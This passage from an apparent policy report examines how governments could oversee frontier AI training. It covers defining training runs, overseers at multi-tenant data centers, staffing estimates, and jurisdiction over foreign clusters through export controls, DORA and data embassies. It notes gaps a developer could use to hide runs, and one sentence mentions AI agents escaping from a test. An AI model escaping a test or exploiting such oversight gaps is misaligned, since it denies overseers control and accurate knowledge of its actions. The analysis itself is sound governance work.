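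The law would need to define a run carefully. Without a rule about checkpoints, the developer could declare four separate runs, each starting from the model the previous one produced. Officials could prevent this by counting all the operations that went into a model and its predecessors, including post-training. They would also have to decide whether to count the computing used to generate training data with another model, since the developer could easily generate that data at a different provider.

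A declaration can't reveal a run that the developer leaves out. The run in the example would take about 115,000 H100s, less than a tenth of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A dishonest developer of Anthropic's size could describe the hidden run as inference, especially if it was reinforcement learning, and its providers would confirm that it had used the stated number of chips.

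Someone would have to compare the declarations with the developer's job-scheduling records, which show what ran at each provider and which checkpoint it started from. An overseer at the developer could read those records for every site. An overseer in any one of the four data centers would have only a quarter of the evidence, so either the developer's overseer or a government office that receives all the providers' reports should add up the shares.

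### One site with many tenants

Much of what an overseer could see at a data center has nothing to do with frontier models. *Data Centers 2026* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Google's Columbus sites have more than a gigawatt of capacity, of which AI uses about 500 megawatts. The rest serves other cloud work. Even specialized AI sites can have several tenants. Epoch AI lists both Anthropic and G42 as users of Lake Mariner, where Fluidstack owns the chips.

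Other tenants have secrets too. A competitor might infer from a sudden increase in a drug company's reserved chips that the company had found something promising. A record of who entered a bank's server room could help a thief. These customers never agreed to frontier AI oversight, and they might take their business elsewhere if an outsider could read their records.

The provider could limit the overseer to the accounts of supervised developers and replace other customers' names with code numbers. The overseer would still see each code's chip-hours and could check that all the accounts added up to the site's total, but could not tell if a code concealed an unregistered developer. Revealing the name behind any account above a speed threshold would be a reasonable compromise. A threshold of 10¹⁹ operations per second would keep nearly all ordinary cloud customers anonymous, though a developer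 with several smaller accounts could still remain hidden.

Physical access is harder to limit. An overseer who can enter only Anthropic's halls can count its declared chips but can't rule out an undeclared cluster next door. Ruling that out would require walking through every tenant's space. The provider could ask overseers to sign confidentiality agreements and wait some years before working for any tenant, but at a site with many tenants, the wait could exclude them from much of the industry.

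### How many overseers each arrangement needs

In 2014, the US Federal Reserve assigned a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, or 120 to 160 people in total. Teams of the same size at the five developers that Epoch AI tracks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) would need 75 to 100 people. Adding teams at Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave would bring the total to 135 to 180. Google and SpaceX also supply computing power, but the teams at their AI labs could oversee that too.

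The Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually posts at least two resident inspectors to each plant. They mostly work weekday business hours, with some visits at night and on weekends, so at times no inspector is on site. Keeping one person there around the clock would take about five employees, because a week has 168 hours, or 4.2 workweeks of 40 hours, and staff also need time for holidays, illness and training.

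| Arrangement | Hours covered | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Teams of 15 to 20 at five developers | Weekdays | 75–100 |
| The same, plus teams at four compute providers | Weekdays | 135–180 |
| Two residents at each of 28 working sites that Epoch linked to the five developers in June 2026 | Weekdays | 56 |
| Two residents at each of the 99 sites in Epoch's latest list | Weekdays | 198 |
| One person always present at each of the 99 sites | All hours | About 495 |
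| Two people always present at each of the 99 sites | All hours | About 990 |
| Visits to each of the 99 sites every three months, by teams of three | Occasional | About 27 |

The last row assumes each team can make 45 visits a year. The figures exclude managers, lawyers and technical staff at the regulator's head office.

The site figures are rough for other reasons too. Some of the 99 sites are outside the United States, and some may not have opened yet. The list is growing as Epoch finds more sites. It had 86 in mid-September, when Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the list's coverage at 44% of the world's AI computing power, up from 26% in March. Because Epoch looked for the largest sites first, covering the rest of that computing power would probably take far more than another 99 posts.

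Placing two residents at each of the 28 sites would take fewer people than placing Federal Reserve-style teams of 15 to 20 specialists at five developers. But two inspectors who know about chips and cabling can't do the work of such a team, and the developers will use many more sites within a year or two. The number of developers should grow much more slowly. If the government also wants site inspections, visiting teams would add relatively little to the cost.

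Having residents work only weekday hours would be a weakness at any location. OpenAI's monitoring alert of 19 July came just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, when no resident with normal hours would have been at work. The overseers would therefore need someone on call. In a team of 15, each person could be on call one week in 15, while two residents at a data center would have to alternate weeks all year.

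## Data centers abroad

A US law could give overseers the right to enter a data center in Texas, but not one in Abu Dhabi. Countries often apply their laws to what their companies do abroad, but their officials can't enforce those laws in another country without its permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this rule in the *Lotus* case in 1927. An overseer who wants to examine a foreign cluster therefore needs the host country's consent or a way to get the evidence without going there.

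Governments can base their authority over a foreign data center on its location, the company behind it or its hardware. The host state has authority because the building is on its land. The home state of the compute provider or developer has authority over that company. The United States also keeps some authority over advanced AI chips after they leave the country, because it sets conditions on their export.

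| Ground | Who can use it | Entry to the site | Demands for records | Penalties afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | The host state | Yes, by force if necessary | Yes, for records on site or within reach of local staff | Fines, seizure of equipment, closure |
| Company | The home state of the provider or developer | Only if the host state agrees | Yes, including records abroad that the company controls | Fines, prosecution, loss of licences at home |
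| Hardware | Mainly the United States | Only if the recipient and the host state agree | Yes, if the export rule or licence requires them | Fines, refusal of further chips, blacklisting |

Authority over a company is more useful for getting records than for getting into buildings. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American cloud company that receives a valid warrant must hand over customer data it controls, even if the server is abroad. Congress wrote that law for criminal investigations, so a safety supervisor would need a separate one. A similar law could let the supervisor demand usage records for a data center in Abu Dhabi from the provider's head office in Seattle.

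The European Union has another source of leverage over American developers, since it can keep their models out of its market. It can use this leverage to demand documents and tests, but it has no right to enter a data center in the Gulf.

### Where the machines are

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, point out that territory could give some power over AI to states with neither a leading developer nor a large market. To find out which states could use this power, they counted the cloud regions (groups of connected data centers in one area) of six large American and Chinese cloud providers in October 2023 and recorded which Nvidia AI chips customers could rent in each region.

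The study found 187 public cloud regions in 39 countries, but only 101 regions in 30 countries offered AI chips. China had 27 of these and the United States 22. Customers could rent the H100, then the most powerful chip for training, in eight American regions and one Dutch region. The study uses "Compute North" for countries with chips suited to training, "Compute South" for those whose chips are more useful for inference, and "Compute Desert" for those with no AI chips in the public cloud.

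The census counted cloud regions rather than chips, and left out private clusters and Google's own processors. It is also three years old, and the Gulf has changed a lot since. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had three cloud regions and no AI chips for rent. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States to build a 1-gigawatt AI data center as part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The first gigawatt would be about the size of Amazon's New Carlisle site.

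Companies are also building data centers in Asia and Europe. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said in *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 ChinaTalk podcast, that Malaysia had been adding about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity over a few years. In July 2025, OpenAI and two partners announced a 230-megawatt site near Narvik, Norway. That October, Google announced that it would spend about $15 billion on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, India, between 2026 and 2030. The tenants of these planned sites could change before the buildings open. The largest working sites for frontier training still appear to be in the United States.

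Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) considers which work the United States should allow abroad, where, and on what conditions. The paper is the first in a series, so it mostly sets out questions. Google.org funds the project, and Google has an interest in the answers. Brookings notes that companies have good reason to run inference near users, who notice delays, but have much more choice about where to train. The paper also raises the risks of theft of model weights, of local laws that could force a company to disclose data or change its operations, and of host states gaining leverage once American companies depend on their sites.

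Brookings also reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. A regulator could hardly keep resident staff at a site under attack, and it might have to rely on records from elsewhere just as the provider was rushing to move work to other sites.

### Export licences and end-use checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, already sends officials to check American goods in other countries. For AI chips that need a licence, the process works roughly as follows:

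1. The exporter applies for a licence and identifies the buyer, the destination and the intended users.
2. BIS considers whether the chips could end up with a Chinese company or a foreign military. It can refuse, or approve the sale with conditions.
3. Before or after shipment, a BIS officer may make an end-use check, visiting the recipient to confirm that the business is real or that the chips are where the licence says they should be.
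4. If the recipient has broken the conditions, BIS can fine it, refuse further licences or put it on the Entity List, which blocks most exports to it.

The conditions can cover remote users as well as the buyer. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the terms for certain chips going to China and Macau. The recipient must vet its own customers and make sure nobody on a US prohibited list gets access, even over a network.

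BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The officer is the closest existing equivalent to a resident overseer for American chips in the Gulf, but covers the country's entire trade in sensitive goods, from drones to chemicals, and has no mandate to examine what AI models can do.

End-use checks also depend on the host government's cooperation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* reports that under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, the United States can tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevent these checks. After 60 days of obstruction, a company can be put on a list of unverified recipients, and after another 60 days it can be put on the Entity List. Because the restrictions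 fall on the company, it has a strong reason to argue for letting the inspectors in.

### The program for trusted data centers

In 2024 BIS tried a different arrangement for data centers, based on its program for validated end users, foreign companies that it had vetted in advance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that a data center that met strict standards for physical security and cybersecurity could receive chips under one general authorization. It no longer needed a licence for each shipment. The host country also had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe and secure, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). Validated end users had to accept on-site reviews by US officials.

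This program was well suited to oversight because the data center's operator, its host government and the United States all agreed to the terms before the chips arrived. An AI regulator could have asked for a few more terms, such as keeping job records or admitting a safety inspector. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule expanded the data center version of the program in January 2025, but BIS abolished that version along with the rest of the rule in November 2026. The general program for validated end users remains.

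### The Gulf deals

The May 2025 agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia included strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of chip users, according to Mondaq (2026). In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports to two AI companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting conditions. The full conditions aren't public. According to Morgan Lewis, some UAE companies developed frameworks for earlier authorizations that cover physical security, cybersecurity and preventing chip diversion. The firm expects these frameworks to shape what the United States asks of other companies in the region.

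In July 2026 BIS began allowing exporters to ship advanced chips to the UAE without a licence if the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. UAE government agencies are on the list. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) names the approved American companies as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, and their subsidiaries. G42 and its cloud company Core42 are approved until 6 April 2027, by which time they must have become US companies or applied to stay on the list. The rule doesn't define what becoming a US company means.

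The list complicates oversight because companies on it need no licence, so BIS can't use a licence to attach conditions to a particular shipment. BIS can still restrict prohibited uses and users, and it can presumably remove a company from the list. But the United States now relies more on its authority over companies such as Amazon or Microsoft, and less on its authority over the chips. The demand that G42 become American is consistent with this shift.

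### Chips that companies rent

Export controls long focused on who received AI chips, which left a gap for companies that only rented them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Chinese companies could apparently rent time on those chips lawfully.

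BIS tried to close the gap with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is:

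12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

With 16-bit arithmetic and 34% utilization, 758 H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. That is a fifth of the EU's threshold for frontier models and a fiftieth of the threshold in the revoked American order, so the rule covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer.

A supplier must obtain information about the data center's customer checks, including who owns or controls the customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), if a data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the prohibited use. Sites that operate as a single pool of computing count together, even if the work is split among them. A data center that later takes on a restricted customer must obtain a licence itself.

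These requirements do not give American officials a right of entry, but they create records that an overseer could use. American companies can receive chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil without a licence only if monthly reports list each transaction's parties, product, quantity and destination. An inspector at a data center in one of those countries could compare the reports with the machines installed there. Under the rule, American law also requires stricter customer checks at a data center in Malaysia than at one in Virginia.

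The legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service wasn't subject to its export rules. BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. A foreign data center could cite both points to contest a licence demand.

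### Two unfinished bills

The Remote Access Security Act would let the government apply export controls to rented computing. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a vendor's blog. In mid-November, however, WilmerHale still described it as proposed. If it isn't law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

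The Chip Security Act would make BIS require a way to track exported AI chips' location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in 2026, and the Senate included a version in its annual defense bill, according to Mondaq. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still circulating revised language for the final defense bill at the start of December. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

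One proposed method of checking a chip's location measures how quickly it answers a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers from the server, since the signal has to travel both ways. The method could show that a chip supposedly in Abu Dhabi wasn't in Shanghai, but not which hall it was in, who was using it or what it was computing. It would therefore replace only a small part of an inspector's work.

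### Inspection with consent under EU law

DORA, the EU law under which financial regulators oversee critical cloud providers, has a procedure for inspections outside the Union. Article 36 sets these conditions:

1. The lead overseer must first be unable to achieve its aims through the provider's EU subsidiary or at premises in the Union.
2. It must consider the foreign inspection necessary, and the inspection must relate directly to services for financial companies in the EU.
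3. The provider must consent.
4. The lead overseer must officially notify the relevant authority in the host country, and that authority must raise no objection.

The EU agencies also make cooperation arrangements with foreign authorities. These set out how the authorities will coordinate visits and exchange information, and can allow a representative of the host authority to join inspections. The arrangements don't create legal obligations for the EU or its member states.

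Inspectors have weaker powers abroad than at home. They can enter premises, examine and copy records, and interview people who agree to talk, but Article 36 doesn't let them seal rooms, summon company representatives or request records of telephone and data traffic. If the visit can't go ahead, the lead overseer works from the documents it has, records what it couldn't check and takes that into account in its recommendations, so a refusal can count against the provider.

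An AI law could copy most of this, but a provider with something to hide would refuse consent. The law would solve that problem if it required developers to include inspection rights in their contracts with providers, as DORA does for banks. The host state could still object, and a contract between two companies can't prevent that.

### Data embassies

Some states have agreed to limit their own authority over a building on their territory. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement on a "data embassy". Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a Luxembourg data center so that the Estonian state could keep working after an invasion or a major cyberattack. The premises are inviolable, much like those of an ordinary embassy, so Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's permission.

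Gulf states have tried to adapt the idea for commercial computing. A 2018 law in Bahrain lets data that certain foreign customers store in local data centers remain under the law of the customer's home country. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published for consultation a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let foreign law govern some data centers or the data in them, with agreements between governments for some types of hub. The draft's later progress is unclear.

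A similar agreement could let AI overseers enter data centers abroad. The United States and the UAE could agree that American safety law applies inside a particular cluster, that American inspectors may enter at short notice, and that Emirati officials may enter in an emergency. The agreement would have to include those inspection rights, because if it only kept the host's officials out, the site would have less oversight than an ordinary building. Brookings points out that no agreement with a host state can guarantee a data center's physical safety.

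Estonia's arrangement protects a government's own data in another EU country. Exempting a private company's model-training cluster, which uses hundreds of megawatts, from local law would be a much bigger concession. A host state would probably want something substantial in return, such as a share of the computing power.

### A US developer trains in the UAE

Suppose an American developer rents a cluster in Abu Dhabi from an American provider. The provider imported the chips under BIS licences, the developer's staff run the training from San Francisco, and customers in Europe use the finished model. Part of this arrangement already exists. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had US licences to ship AI chips equivalent in total to 81,900 of Nvidia's older A100s to its data centers in the UAE. That is roughly 26,000 H100s, so the cluster would be small by frontier standards.

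| Authority | At the site in the UAE | At the developer's offices in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| United States | An end-use check by BIS, with UAE cooperation; the provider's usage records, through its US headquarters | Anything that US law authorizes, including entry; at present mainly safety frameworks and incident reports under California law, with evaluators by agreement |
| UAE | Entry, chip counts, power readings, local access logs and interviews with local staff; it can also disconnect the site | Nothing directly; it would have to ask US authorities for help |
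| European Union | Nothing by right under the AI Act; possibly a visit under DORA | Documents, source code and access to the model, as conditions of serving Europe; no right to enter |

The United States has by far the greatest reach in this case but has asked its officials to do little with it. A BIS officer in Abu Dhabi could confirm that the chips were there and that no Chinese company was renting them, but would have no instructions to ask whether agents had escaped from a test. Congress could give a safety supervisor access to the developer's records of every run, wherever the machines were, without the UAE's permission.

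Anthropic isn't on the July list, which complicates future shipments because the exemption requires every end user to be approved. If Anthropic rented a cluster from Amazon in Abu Dhabi, it is unclear whether BIS would count Anthropic as an end user or only as Amazon's customer. In the November rule, BIS treated chips as being for a company if that company remotely used more than half of the data center's computing, but it was discussing Chinese and similar customers. If BIS applied the same reasoning to Anthropic, the shipment would need a licence, to which BIS could attach conditions.

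The UAE has the only unconditional right to enter. Its officials could count the machines, read the meters and stop the run within minutes by cutting the power. But they would learn very little about the model, especially if the developer used confidential computing, and the engineers who could explain the run would be in California. If the UAE ordered the provider to show officials the developer's data and an American licence forbade that access, the provider would have to break one country's law or the other's.

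The EU's AI Act applies to the developer because it offers the model in Europe. The developer's technical documentation must include the computing power and time used for training, so the European Commission could learn the scale of the Abu Dhabi run without going there. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU market or withdraw it.

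These powers don't help much with a model that the developer never offers in Europe. If a developer used a data center in Abu Dhabi to train an internal research model like the one in the Hugging Face break-in, and then used the model only in California, the Commission would have little basis for demanding anything until the model caused harm in Europe.

A DORA inspection in Abu Dhabi would be possible only if the cluster directly supported services for European financial companies. A training cluster probably wouldn't qualify, though it might if the provider also used it to answer European banks' questions. Even then, the inspectors would focus on whether the service was secure and reliable. If the provider runs the finished model in a European data center, the host country can use its territorial powers over that site.

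### Why a host state might refuse

A host state could reasonably see a foreign AI inspector as a spy. An inspector who could read a provider's customer list in Abu Dhabi would learn which local companies and government agencies were buying computing power, and how much. Even a chip count might reveal the size of a military project. A host could fairly ask for the same access at New Carlisle, where the United States would have similar worries about an Emirati inspector.

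Host states may also object that the United States sets the rules while they bear the burdens and risks. They supply the land and electricity, and since March 2026 they have known that a data center can be a target for missiles and drones. Under the November rule, the United States may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. A government that accepts inspectors under such pressure may help them as little as possible.

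Supporters of inspection can answer some of these objections by limiting the visits. The inspectors could see only the accounts of supervised developers, a host official could accompany them, and both governments could receive the findings. Reciprocal visits would make the arrangement fairer, though they would be hard to get through Congress. Alternatively, the host could collect the evidence itself. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) in The Vanguard USA, a minor outlet. Foreign regulators could ask for those disclosures without sending inspectors.

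But a host state may have a stake in the company it is supposed to inspect. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. An Emirati inspector who found a serious problem at a G42 site would have to report it within a government in which he is one of the most powerful people. In that case, joint inspections would be more credible than local ones, and records from the developer's American offices would help check both.

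### Whether work would move to lenient countries

The other common objection is that strict oversight would drive training abroad. A company that didn't want an inspector in its Indiana data center could rent machines in a country that promised not to send one. The growth of data centers in Southeast Asia shows that companies can use computing power abroad when rules make it hard to get at home. That growth took only a few years, and the companies involved didn't have to move their staff.

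That experience applies only partly to safety oversight. Chinese companies moved their computing because they couldn't buy the best chips at home. OpenAI and Anthropic can buy as much computing in the United States as they can pay for and suppliers can build, and they have signed contracts there worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A resident inspector would have to be extremely disruptive to justify abandoning those contracts. Brookings notes that power shortages, permits and local opposition may push some building abroad anyway, although the United States is still among the fastest countries at connecting new sites to power.

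How easily a developer could escape oversight also depends on what the law covers. A developer could avoid a law that applied only to data centers on American soil by moving its training to Abu Dhabi. If the law applied to the developer itself, the supervisor could still read the code and job records in San Francisco after the training moved. To escape, the developer would have to move its headquarters and many of its researchers, and it would probably still want American chips and customers.

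Rules on chips and market access can discourage some developers from training in lenient countries to avoid oversight. The United States can refuse chips to a site in such a country, and the EU can demand documents from anyone who wants to offer a model in Europe. But a developer with no American parent company could train on chips outside American control, in a country that welcomed it, and use the model only internally. Only the host state could then send an inspector into the building.
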